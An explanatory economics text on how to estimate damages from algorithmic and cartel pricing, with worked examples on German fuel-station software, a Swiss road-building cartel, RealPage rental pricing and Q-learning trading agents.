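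Even a correct estimate of the overcharge slightly understates the harm, because it leaves out people who stopped buying when the price rose and so have no purchase to base a claim on.

### Pricing software at German fuel stations

Assad and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to estimate how pricing algorithms affected German fuel stations. They had no list of the stations that used such software, so they used detailed price records to infer when a station had adopted it. They looked for sudden changes in how often the station changed its price, how quickly it responded to its rivals, and similar behaviour.

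They then looked separately at stations with and without local competitors. A station with no competitor nearby has nobody to collude with, but software might still raise its margin by predicting demand better. After adoption, margins rose at stations with competitors but not at those without. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. The increase usually cited from the original 2020 paper is about 28% relative to two-station areas where neither adopted, and the increase took roughly a year to appear.

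A 28% increase in the margin is a much smaller percentage increase in the price. In the two-seller market, it would raise the competitive margin from 0.473 to 0.605 and the price from 1.473 to 1.605, a price increase of about 9%. The percentage would be smaller still for a product like fuel, where the margin is a smaller part of the price.

The results are good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Brown and MacKay blamed unequal repricing speeds for higher prices among online retailers, but these do not explain the pattern here well, because a single station with faster software made no difference. The delay may have occurred because the algorithms needed time to learn to keep prices high, or because the stations' owners needed time to learn how to use the software. Assad and colleagues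 acknowledge that even proving an effect on margins does not identify the strategies behind it.

A more basic worry is that stations chose whether to adopt the software. A station might adopt it because new housing nearby will bring more customers. Its margin would have risen anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the software's effect. To address this, the researchers used an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other effect on its margin. Their main instrument was adoption by the station's brand, since a head office can promote software to all its stations regardless of local conditions.

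In a simplified example, suppose 60% of stations adopt the software at brands that promote it and 10% do at other brands, and average margins rise by 0.05 more at the promoting brands. Adoption differs by 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of adopting on a station's margin is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The estimate is wrong if the promoting brands did something else at the same time that affected margins, such as ending a discount scheme.

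These estimates compare stations that have the software with stations that do not, which may not be the comparison a court needs. If each station bought the software independently and the law is as Assad and colleagues described it, the whole increase in margins was lawful and damages are zero. If the software company unlawfully passed confidential data between competing stations, the but-for world has the software without the data sharing. The 28% would then overstate the damages if the software would have raised margins even without the shared data.

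### A road-building cartel with known dates

An analyst's task is easier when documents show exactly when the sellers colluded. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) studies road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, who ran a cartel under a written agreement from January 1999 to March 2005. The firms decided at compulsory weekly meetings who would win each contract, and the others submitted higher bids to make the competition look real. Any firm that broke the rules risked losing its supply of asphalt.

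The researchers compared bids in 183 tenders during the cartel with bids in 40 tenders in the year or so after it ended. They used double machine learning, in which computer models estimate from the data how other factors affect both the bids and the chance that a tender took place during the cartel. The method then compares bids made in similar circumstances, including how far each firm was from the site, how much work it already had, and the same facts about its competitors.

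The lowest bids, which almost always set the price the canton paid, were 56% to 92% higher under the cartel, depending on the years included. A simpler regression that allowed for a steady trend over time gave 56% for the lowest bids and 45% for all bids. Imhof and colleagues summarise the overcharge as roughly 45% to 90%, compared with a median of 23% in a large survey of earlier cartel estimates.

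They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. They pretended that the cartel had started in 2002 and compared 2002–2004 with 1999–2001, although the firms colluded throughout both periods. The difference in the lowest bids was about 7% and not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the margin of error would allow a false effect of up to about 53%. The main estimates are also imprecise. The 56% estimate from the tenders closest to the end of the cartel has a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 102%.

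The listed controls do not include job size, which is a larger concern. The average contract was worth about 1.36 million francs during the cartel and 0.85 million afterwards. Lower prices could explain this gap, but so could a shift to smaller jobs, and the method may not separate the two.

The Swiss competition authority independently compared the lowest bids with the canton engineers' advance cost estimates for every job, which account for the job's size. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to or above the estimates, and after March 2005 they were about 30 percentage points lower. If bids fell from 100% of the estimate to 70%, cartel prices were about 43% above later prices. That supports the lower end of the researchers' range better than the upper end.

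The engineers' estimates would have been a very poor benchmark on their own because they had come to reflect the cartel's prices. An analyst in 2004 who treated them as the competitive price would have found almost no overcharge. A regression that controlled for them as a measure of cost would also have missed most of the overcharge.

An analyst who chose comparison markets by checking whether bids followed costs might also have mistaken Ticino for a competitive market, because the cartel usually gave contracts to low-cost firms and ranked the losing bids similarly. When the researchers applied two standard tests for collusion to 103 pairs of firms, only 4% of pairs failed both and 42% passed both.

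### Sellers outside the cartel

Sellers outside a cartel often raise their prices when the cartel raises its prices, because customers who leave the cartel come to them. Economists call this umbrella pricing. Suppose the two-seller market has a third seller with a similar product. If all three compete, each charges 1.370. If two of them collude at 1.70, the third earns most by charging 1.496. Its customers then pay 0.126 more than they would without the cartel, even though their seller has made no agreement.

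An analyst who treats the outsider's price as the competitive price will estimate the colluding sellers' overcharge at 0.204, when it is actually 0.330. The analyst will also miss the overcharge to the outsider's customers, which is about 30% of the total in this example. Imhof and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Texas, where schools bought milk through auctions and non-members' higher bids accounted for at least 35% of the harm from a cartel. The EU principle that anyone harmed can claim full compensation also covers an outsider's customers, if they can prove that the cartel caused their loss.

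An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing a comparison market too far away for customers to switch to, but distant markets are more likely to have different costs and demand. The analyst can also use the outsider's own price from before the cartel, if it is available.

### Prices after the agreement ends

Prices after a cartel can also be a misleading benchmark. Former members still know each other's costs and how each reacts to a price cut, so they may keep prices high without any contact. They also have a reason to do so if they expect a lawsuit, because a low price after the cartel would increase the damages. Suppose the price falls from 1.70 to 1.60 when the agreement ends, but would have been 1.473 without the agreement. Using 1.60 as the benchmark gives an estimated overcharge of 0.10 instead of 0.227.

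Learning agents could make this worse. If a regulator closes the channel two agents used to communicate, each agent still has the pricing strategy it learned while the channel was open. It may keep charging 1.70 until someone retrains it, so a before-and-after comparison would show no effect from the channel.

If the infringement caused the high prices that followed it, those prices are part of the harm. The analyst should then extend the damages period until prices settle, and use prices from before the infringement or from another market as the benchmark. If the end of a cartel sets off a price war, later prices would be unusually low, and using them as the benchmark would overstate the overcharge. In Ticino, bids fell sharply once the cartel ended, so lingering high prices are not an obvious problem there, but a single year of later data cannot show whether the new prices were normal.

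### When the comparison market uses the same software

A company that sells pricing software has an incentive to sell it in more than one town. Assad and colleagues mention that at least one supplier in Germany advertised that several fuel brands used its product. If the same software raises prices from 1.473 to 1.70 in both the affected market and the comparison market, the difference-in-differences estimate of the overcharge is zero.

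Partial adoption is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst uses many comparison markets and believes that none has the software, but a fifth of them do. Their average price rises by about 0.045, and the estimate falls from 0.227 to about 0.18. That is almost the same estimate as when costs rise everywhere, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from prices alone. Studies that infer adoption from pricing patterns, as the German one did, are especially prone to this error, which makes the software look less harmful than it is.

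A court can order the software company to disclose its customer records, which would show the markets that are really free of its product. Once nearly every market has adopted the software, there may be no suitable comparison market left. The analyst then has to rely on prices from before the software was introduced, which may be many years old, or simulate the market from estimates of costs and demand.

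## Simulating the but-for world: rental pricing software

An analyst who has no untouched market for comparison can estimate the but-for price with a model of the market. Economists have done this for apartment rents in the United States, where many competing landlords get their prices from one software company, RealPage.

### What the software takes in and returns

RealPage's pricing programs are YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in December 2017. Together they price about 4.2 million apartments, or 10% of rented homes in American metropolitan areas, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026).

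The Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026) lists the private information that landlords allegedly had to hand over, including the rents they charged, the discounts they offered and which apartments were about to become available. LRO needed less of this information than the other two programs. In return for the information, landlords get a recommended rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed clients to accept them automatically, and that managers who refused had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

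According to RealPage, a program first uses the building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether the rent should go up or down. It then uses data from many landlords to estimate the elasticity of demand (how strongly renters react to a change in rent), which determines the size of the change.

RealPage has not made public whether the programs use the elasticity of demand for one building or for all clients' buildings together. Renters can move next door if one building raises its rent alone, but far fewer leave if every client raises rents together. A program that uses the single-building elasticity recommends competitive rents, while one that uses the joint elasticity recommends coordinated rents. The landlords' data and the manager's screen could look the same in both cases.

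### How the simulation works

A structural simulation has four steps.

1. Estimate demand from rents, occupancy and renters' choices.
2. Assume how the sellers set the observed prices, and work out what their costs must have been for those prices to be the best choice.
3. Keep the demand and the costs, but assume that each seller now maximises only its own profit.
4. Recompute the prices.

The assumption in the second step can determine the result. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.70, and the analyst knows demand but not cost. Let $\tau$ be the weight each seller gives its rival's profit relative to its own, so 0 is competition and 1 is full coordination. The inferred cost $c$ then satisfies

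$$p - c = \frac{0.25}{1-(1+\tau)s}$$

where $s$ is each seller's share, 0.435 at this price.

| Assumed weight on the rival's profit | Inferred cost | Simulated competitive price | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.258 | 1.700 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 1.000 | 1.473 | 0.227 |
| 1 | −0.210 | 0.290 | 1.410 |

The true cost is 1.00, so the middle row is right. An analyst who assumes competition finds no harm, and one who assumes full coordination finds absurdly large harm. The second mistake is easy to spot here because the cost comes out negative, but a less extreme mistake would produce a believable cost.

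Prices from a second market can help the analyst judge whether sellers compete or coordinate. Suppose two sellers charge 1.925 in one town and three charge 2.00 in another, and the analyst has good reason to think that costs are the same in both. If the sellers compete, the inferred costs are 1.53 in the first town and 1.67 in the second. If they coordinate fully, the inferred cost is 1.00 in both, which fits the assumption of equal costs much better. The test requires something that changes markups but is unrelated to costs, such as the number of rivals.

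### The White House estimate

In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost renters an average of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, in apartments priced with it. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion. At $840 a year each, that implies about 4.5 million apartments, slightly more than Calder-Wang and Kim's 4.2 million.

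In its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, the Council of Economic Advisers assumed that landlords using the same program already coordinated their rents, relying on an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper for evidence. That draft estimated an elasticity of −4.79 for a single building, meaning it would lose 4.79% of its renters if it raised rent by 1%, and −1.93 for all rental apartments together. The council interpolated linearly between the two elasticities based on the program's market share.

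A simplified example with one program gives almost the same result as the national average. Suppose the program prices 22% of a city's apartments at $1,750 a month. The group's elasticity is

$$-4.79 + 0.22 \times (4.79 - 1.93) \approx -4.16$$

A profit-maximising seller's markup, as a fraction of price, is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. The markup is therefore 24% of the rent, and the cost is $1,329. With the same cost and an elasticity of −4.79, a landlord pricing independently would charge $1,680, which is $70 less.

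The estimate is sensitive to the two elasticities. With the values from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version, −3.26 and −1.30, the same example gives $118. The council had only average rents and software use for each metropolitan area, and it described its figures as informative about the size of the average cost, not as precise values. It also considered the total a lower bound because the total left out umbrella pricing by landlords without the software.

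According to the appendix, the calculation assumes landlords would compete without the software. If they would have coordinated anyway, the software did not cause the whole $70.

### Testing for coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly data from 2005 to 2019 on more than 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They relied on conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which program. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments had the software.

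In 2009, in the middle of a recession, rents were about 3.8% lower in buildings that used the software than in buildings without it in the same city and price range. By 2015, after the market recovered, they were about 2.7% higher. Coordination alone should not lower rents in a recession, so the lower rents in 2009 are fairly good evidence that the software helped rents follow demand. The lower rents should also have raised occupancy that year, but the evidence for that is weaker, since only one of the three statistical methods found a significant increase.

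They then looked at neighbourhoods and found that as more nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged more and had more vacancies. Going from no use to universal use would raise rents by about 4% and lower occupancy by about 4 percentage points for YieldStar, and by about 7% and 6 percentage points for LRO. Faster reactions to demand cannot explain this pattern on their own, because they should move rent and occupancy in the same direction, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could.

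To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modeled renters' choices in ten cities and inferred each building's costs twice, first assuming that buildings compete and then assuming that they coordinate. They then tested which set of costs was less related to the rivals a building faced, much as in the example with two towns. A building with many similar competitors nearby should have a lower markup if it competes with them, but its unexplained costs have no obvious reason to differ.

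For 2009–2017, the test favoured coordination among users of the same program. The paper's text gives test statistics for full coordination of 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage's own program, while its table gives 2.21 and 2.82. All four exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The test found no significant evidence of coordination *between* users of the two programs. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all its clients was 1.48, below that threshold.

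The test shows which of two models fits better, but both could be wrong. It also doesn't identify what caused the pricing. RealPage could have designed the software to maximize joint profit, but a program that underestimated how easily renters move could produce similar rents without any agreement. The cause affects damages because the legal but-for world includes high prices that sellers would have reached lawfully.

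### Why the estimate is only $25

In 2019 the difference between the coordinated and competitive markups averaged $24.9 a month, or 1.4% of rent. Over 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. The difference would have been $53.1 a month if RealPage had coordinated all its clients after the merger. Calder-Wang and Kim used the $53 figure as the headline result in conference slides six days after the date on the paper, although the test did not significantly favour that case.

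The council's method gave $118 in the simplified example with the newer elasticities, so the elasticities do not explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is so much lower. Their figure is probably lower mainly because their model tracks where renters would go. When a building raises its rent, only 21% of the renters it loses move to another building in the data, and the rest go to other rented homes.

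Coordination pays only if a group gets some of those renters back. Let $D$ be the fraction of lost renters who move to a building in the same group. If the buildings are similar, the coordinated markup is

$$m_{\text{joint}} = \frac{m_{\text{own}}}{1-D}$$

With a rent of $1,798 and an elasticity of −3.26, the independent markup is about $552. If a sixth of the 21% choose a building that uses the same program, $D$ is 0.035 and the markup rises by $20. This rough estimate is close to the $25 from the full model.

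Calder-Wang and Kim consider $25 a probable lower bound, because it too leaves out umbrella pricing. However, their estimate can also overstate the change, because they compare markups at the observed rents instead of recomputing the whole market. In the two-seller market at 1.70, for example, the two markups differ by 0.258, but the price would fall by only 0.227. This error should be small for apartments, since each building has a tiny share of its market.

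### Which world without coordination?

Both estimates leave the software and its data in place and change only whose profit it maximises. Other but-for worlds give different answers.

Suppose the two sellers are apartment buildings, and each is full half the time, independently of the other. A renter finds vacancies in both buildings a quarter of the time, in only one half the time, and in neither a quarter of the time. Shared software has data on which buildings are full. It sets the joint-profit price of 1.925 when both have vacancies, and 1.802 when only one does. Renters' average surplus is 0.227.

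| But-for world | Price | Renters' surplus | Harm from coordination | Efficiency gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software, price left at 2.00 after demand fell | 2.000 | 0.155 | −0.072 | None |
| No software, price left at 1.50 after demand rose | 1.500 | 0.438 | 0.211 | None |
| Software that uses only the landlord's own data | 1.705 | 0.307 | 0.080 | Some |
| Shared data with independent pricing | 1.473 or 1.802 | 0.324 | 0.097 | All |
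| Software designed for one client's profit, with shared data | 1.473 or 1.802 | 0.324 | 0.097 | All |

**No software.** The sign of the harm depends on whether managers' outdated rents are too high or too low. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software had markups 49% too high in 2009–2011 and 29% too low in 2016–2019. In their calculation for Seattle, the software lowered its users' rents in 2009, because coordination raised rents only slightly and reacting to demand lowered them by more. By 2019 both effects raised rents. The surplus of 0.438 in the table is an overestimate, because cheap apartments fill up quickly and later renters find nothing.

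If the program uses only the landlord's own data, it can still react to vacancies in its own building, which RealPage says matter more than competitors' rents. But it has no data on whether the other building is full, so it charges a compromise price of 1.705.

**Shared data with independent pricing.** Each landlord now charges 1.473 when both have vacancies and 1.802 when only its own building does. Renters lose when only one building has vacancies, but they gain more when both do. Doane, Froeb and colleagues use this argument in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* to defend sharing occupancy data. They compare it to a shop offering discounts only to customers who live near its rival, which forces the rival to respond and lowers average prices.

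In the example, renters gain 0.017 from data sharing if landlords then compete. If the same data make coordination possible, renters lose 0.080 compared with software that uses only each landlord's own data. The benefit of sharing is therefore a weak defence unless something keeps landlords' pricing independent.

**Software designed for one client's profit.** As Calder-Wang and Kim summarise it, the economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2022 that an outside supplier of pricing software should want to recommend competitive prices, because high ones could put clients off. This is a reason to expect the software to set each client's prices independently.

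In the original two-seller market, for example, a single client that followed a recommendation to charge 1.925 while its rival charged 1.473 would earn 0.118 instead of 0.223. Even if both sellers had the program, each would be tempted to undercut the other.

Calder-Wang and Kim point out that the incentive can change as the number of clients grows. Two clients who both follow a coordinated recommendation earn 0.337 each, well above the competitive 0.223, so the supplier can show them that its product raises their earnings. Harrington's argument is therefore strongest for a supplier trying to win its first clients in a city, and weaker for one that already serves most of the potential clients there.

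Even a program that serves only one client might set a different price from the one in the table, since it could use a coercive rule like those Brown and MacKay studied.

### Full buildings and the case for the defence

Doane and colleagues argue that landlords gain little from coordinating because apartment buildings are usually almost full. (Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, but they do not state in the article for which side.) When neighbouring buildings are full, they cannot take renters who want to leave a building that raises its rent. In the markup formula, $D$ falls towards zero, and so does the gain from coordination.

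Renters don't necessarily pay less as a result. A landlord whose neighbours are full loses fewer renters by raising the rent, so independent rents rise too, which closes the gap. The same happened in the two-seller market when stock was so short that competition alone produced the monopoly price.

How much this matters depends on how full the buildings are. Doane and colleagues cite an average occupancy of 94.3% in February 2026. At that rate, a building with 194 apartments, the average in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, has about 11 empty, enough to take a few renters from a neighboring building. In the same data, greater use of one program is associated with lower occupancy, so landlords who use it may have a higher vacancy rate than the national average.

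Doane and colleagues also suggest that limited capacity explains Calder-Wang and Kim's small estimate. But that estimate comes from a demand model in which renters can choose any building, full or not. If full buildings do prevent many moves, that is a reason to think the true gain is smaller than $25.

Their other argument is that better forecasts should lower rents and fill buildings. An uncertain landlord, like the seller with one unit and two days to sell it, may hold out for a better-paying tenant, and better forecasts make waiting less attractive. There is little support for this in Calder-Wang and Kim's data from the recovery years of 2012 to 2018, when occupancy was about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower in buildings with the software. Better forecasts may still have helped fill buildings, but other effects must have outweighed them.

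### What the remedies imply

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law.

Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' private information to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026)). According to Doane and colleagues, any lease data used for training must be at least twelve months old, and the models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices, as ProPublica reports, and accept a court-appointed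 monitor.

The but-for world closest to the settlement's terms is one where the software uses mainly the landlord's own data. Doane and colleagues object that the settlement cuts off current, local information that would let landlords compete harder when their rivals have vacancies. They are right that this loss hurts renters if landlords price independently. But the Justice Department argued that landlords did not price independently, and in the example with two buildings, ending coordination helps renters far more than losing the shared data hurts them.

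Nine states are still suing RealPage. Around the start of October 2026, the court ruled that the federal settlement was not grounds for dismissing their claims (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). The states want to end both the sharing of private data and the coordination of rents, which again suggests that the benchmark should be software that uses each landlord's own data. Some landlords have already settled. LivCor, for instance, agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' private data to set rents.

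In a separate case in Tennessee, 41 landlords and management companies agreed to pay renters $359.9 million without admitting liability. The court gave the settlement final approval on 15 October 2026. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) called it "not the final word necessarily". The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue. *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters have asked the court to let them sue as a group.

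The administrators will divide the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the market (IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*). The court has not decided whether any of these estimates is correct. Even the lowest is above Calder-Wang and Kim's average of 1.4%. The fund is much smaller than either national estimate of harm would suggest. At $1.26 billion a year, the harm over the seven years it covers would come to nearly $9 billion. But a settlement also reflects the chance of losing at trial, and this one does not include every defendant.

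If the remaining claims reach trial, the right but-for world will depend on which conduct the court finds unlawful, as in the Comcast case. The renters allege that landlords shared private data and used RealPage's recommendations to coordinate rent increases. If both are unlawful, the but-for world includes the software but not the shared data. If only the coordination is unlawful, the but-for world also includes the shared data, and the estimate should be more like Calder-Wang and Kim's.

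New York has gone further with a new law that Doane and colleagues describe as a ban on algorithmic pricing in rental markets. RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds. A complete ban implies a world without the software as the benchmark. It would end coordination through the software, but renters would also lose whatever they gain when the software lowers rents quickly in a recession.

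A remedy that kept the shared data but required independent pricing would preserve the most efficiency. It would have to control what the program maximises, for example by requiring each recommendation to use the elasticity of demand facing that client's building alone. Someone would have to inspect the code to check compliance, since they may not be able to tell from the rents alone which elasticity the program used.

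## Trading algorithms and outsiders with different interests

In most of the examples so far, the outsiders were buyers who all wanted a lower price. Financial markets have several kinds of outsiders, and their interests conflict. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to news, such as a saver who sells shares to pay for a house. Others are professional traders who compete with the AI agents. A third group, such as companies deciding whether to expand, never trades but relies on prices for information. When agents change how they trade, one of these groups can gain while another loses, even when both are measured against the same benchmark.

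### Speculators that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study agents that know what an asset is worth and have to decide how much to trade. Each round has a new asset, worth 1 on average, and four kinds of participants:

- two speculators, which learn the asset's true value $v$ and place orders $x_1$ and $x_2$;
- noise traders, who buy or sell a random amount $u$;
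- price-only investors, who ignore news, buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above (some follow chart patterns, and others are institutions hedging a risk);
- a dealer, which sees the total of the first two groups' orders and sets the price, trying to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the true value.

With many price-only investors, the price is approximately

$$p = 1 + \lambda(x_1 + x_2 + u), \qquad \lambda = 0.002$$

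and each speculator earns $(v-p)x_i$. A larger order moves the price towards the true value, which lowers the profit per unit for both speculators. They therefore earn more together if both hold back.

The non-collusive reference point is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where the price moves on average two thirds of the way to the true value, so an asset worth 2 trades at about 1.67. In a full cartel, the price moves only halfway, to 1.50. By the model's formulas, each speculator earns about 48.9 per round in the Nash equilibrium and 55.0 in the cartel.

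Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and ran 1,000 sessions. With little noise trading, the collusion index averaged about 0.75. Each program earned about 54, only 10% above the Nash profit, because even a full cartel would earn 12.5% above it.

Other market participants rely more on the price than on the speculators' profits. Dou and colleagues find that greater collusion makes prices less informative and markets less liquid. At an index of 0.75, their formulas imply that an asset worth 2 trades at about 1.58, and the average pricing error is 25% larger than in the Nash equilibrium. Their measure of informativeness, the variance of the speculators' orders divided by that of noise orders, falls by about 23%. Their measure of liquidity, the size of the noise order that changes the dealer's holdings by one unit, falls by about 30%.

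### Punishment and learning errors

The programs reached high profits in two ways. The first, which occurred with little noise and many price-only investors, was to punish aggressive trading. The experimenters tested this by adding an unexpected noise order after training. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's typical trade brought no response. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, the index fell to zero.

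With a lot of noise, the programs could not tell from the price whether their rival had traded aggressively. When the experimenters forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react. Profits were high anyway because of a learning error. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a speculator, the price jumps and a large order loses money. The program then gives large orders a low score and stops trying them, so a score lowered by bad luck is never corrected. Scores that are too high do get corrected, because the program keeps using the orders that seem to work.

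A regulator that limited the programs' memory might therefore stop the punishment but make the learning errors worse. Training sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which is a reason for caution, as it was with earlier Q-learning experiments.

### Who pays the speculators

When there is little noise, the two speculators make a combined profit of 108, almost all of it from price-only investors. Those investors would lose 98 in the Nash equilibrium, so collusion increases their loss by about 10.

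With more noise (a standard deviation of 100), noise traders lose 20 and price-only investors lose 88. Collusion adds almost nothing to the noise traders' loss, because $\lambda$ hardly depends on how the speculators trade. They would also lose 20 in the Nash equilibrium.

When the standard deviation is 250, noise traders lose 125, and price-only investors *gain* 16 compared with not trading at all. Price-only investors would have gained 27 if the speculators had competed, so collusion cost them 11. If the speculators had been absent, price-only investors would have gained the full 125.

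Noise traders are more exposed when price-only investors are scarce. In the limiting case with none, a full cartel costs noise traders about 6% more than two competing speculators would. In a simulation with few price-only investors, Dou and colleagues report that the speculators earned about 0.54 each and noise traders lost 1.08. (Their pricing formula puts the noise traders' loss at about 0.80, with price-only investors losing most of the rest.)

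People who use prices for information are worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, but how much worse off depends on what they know. With little noise, someone who knew that the speculators were holding back could work out that a price of 1.58 meant a value of 2. This correction is much less reliable when there is a lot of noise.

### Dealers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, put the learning programs on the other side of the trade, as dealers. Two dealers each quote a price to a client who wants to buy one share. The client values the share at its true value plus a private amount, positive or negative, that reflects the client's own reasons for trading. The client buys at the lower quote if it is below that valuation.

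A dealer has to charge more than the share's average value just to break even, because clients are likelier to buy when the share is worth more. Suppose a share is worth 90 or 110 with equal probability, and the client buys 40% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The shares a dealer sells are then worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 110 = 102 on average. The break-even price $a^*$ satisfies

$$a^* = \mathrm{E}[v \mid \text{the client buys at } a^*]$$

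This is also the one-shot Nash price, because the dealers sell identical shares. An analyst who used the average value of 100 as the benchmark would wrongly count the extra 2 as harm.

Colliard and colleagues trained Q-learning dealers on a million clients in each of 1,000 runs. Prices fell at first but then settled well above break-even. HEC Paris' research summary, *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), reports that they were sometimes almost twice as high. The dealers had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish each other. Prices stayed high because the dealers failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. A dealer that tries a lower price may lose money because the client walks away or the share turns out to be valuable, and it becomes less likely to try again as it experiments less.

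The gap above break-even is larger when

- clients' private reasons for buying vary more;
- clients have no better information than the dealers;
- there are fewer dealers;
- the minimum price step is very small, so the dealers have too many prices to test.

When clients have no better information, they pay a lower price but lose more relative to what competing dealers would charge, because the markup over break-even is higher.

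The harm can also grow without any change in price. When the share becomes less volatile, the break-even price falls but trained dealers keep their old price, although they soon raise their price when volatility increases. In the example, if the dealers charge 104 and the possible values narrow to 95 and 105 with the same buying probabilities, the break-even price falls from 102 to 101 and the markup rises from 2 to 3.

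### Later evidence

Other simulations support the finding that learning dealers charge too much. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cont and Xiong in which dealers using deep reinforcement learning also settled above the competitive benchmark. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) reports persistent overpricing by adaptive agents. Real markets provide some indirect evidence too. Colliard and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Canadian stocks in which the entry of more high-frequency dealers improved liquidity. That result fits their simulations better than the standard theory that two dealers are enough for competitive pricing.

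Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues' definition does not require harm to outsiders either. It requires profits above the Nash level and the option of a short-term gain at the expense of others, who in their model are the other speculators. Brown's objection does not affect the estimate that price-only investors lose about 10.

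*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the broader concern that agents that share training data or an underlying model may all make the same mistakes. Markets can cope with traders' mistakes when those mistakes are unrelated.

### Gains and losses by group

The table compares observed outcomes with each reference point. The figures for speculators are per round and assume many price-only investors.

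| Group | AI speculators, compared with Nash | AI speculators, compared with a full cartel | AI dealers, compared with break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-only investors | Lose about 10 | Gain about 2 | Not in the model |
| People trading for private reasons | Almost no change | Almost no change | Lose |
| Rival speculators | Not studied | Not studied | Not in the model |
| Rival dealers that do not use the software | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
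| People who rely on prices | Lose | Gain | Lose, but the source gives no size |

Price-only investors and people who rely on prices lose compared with the Nash benchmark but gain compared with the cartel benchmark. Better-informed clients of the AI dealers also lose compared with the break-even price, because they pay the same markup as everyone else.

Adding these effects together can hide the losses. In the speculators' market, every trade has two sides, so the trading profits of all participants sum to zero under any benchmark, and an analyst who added them all up would never find harm. Leaving out the speculators, as consumer surplus leaves out sellers, reveals a loss of about 10. But that total gives a pensioner's dollar the same weight as a hedge fund's, and it omits people who don't trade.

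The opposite rule, which counts cooperation as harmful if any outside group loses, would count much ordinary competition as harmful. Suppose two firms pool their research and enter the market as a third speculator. If all three speculators compete, each existing speculator's profit falls from 48.9 to 27.5. Price-only investors lose about 82 instead of 98, and prices become more informative. Most people would welcome the new firm's entry, even though the existing speculators are outsiders who lose from the cooperation.

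### When a merger changes everyone else's payoff

In the simplest coalition games, a group's value depends only on its own members, so a merger cannot affect anyone else. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced games in partition function form, which allow such effects. A partition $P$ lists which players are acting together, and $w(C;P)$ is the payoff of group $C$ under that partition. If two other groups merge and the partition becomes $P'$, the externality on $C$ is

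$$w(C;P') - w(C;P)$$

This example adds a third seller to the two-seller market. The table shows the payoffs in the one-shot equilibrium, with the buyers treated as a single group.

| Sellers acting together | Profit of each merged seller | Profit of each separate seller | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.120 | 0.911 |
| Two | 0.146 | 0.180 | 0.787 |
| All three | 0.250 | – | 0.347 |

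When two of the three sellers merge, they raise their prices to 1.541, and the third raises its price to 1.430. The externality is +0.060 for the third seller and −0.124 for buyers. Because of umbrella pricing, the third seller gains more than either merged seller. These externalities are measured against the starting partition, in which all three sellers act separately. If all three had been acting together and one left, the same outcome would count as a gain of 0.440 for buyers.

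In the trading market, outsiders can gain in total even though one group of them loses. Suppose two of three speculators start to maximise their joint profit when there is little noise. The third speculator gains about 21 and price-only investors lose about 15, so outsiders gain 6 in total. The pair loses 6, so it has no reason to do this deliberately in a single round, but learning errors could lead two programs to hold back their trades in a similar way. People who rely on prices also lose, because the price moves only two thirds of the way to the true value instead of three quarters, but this total excludes them.
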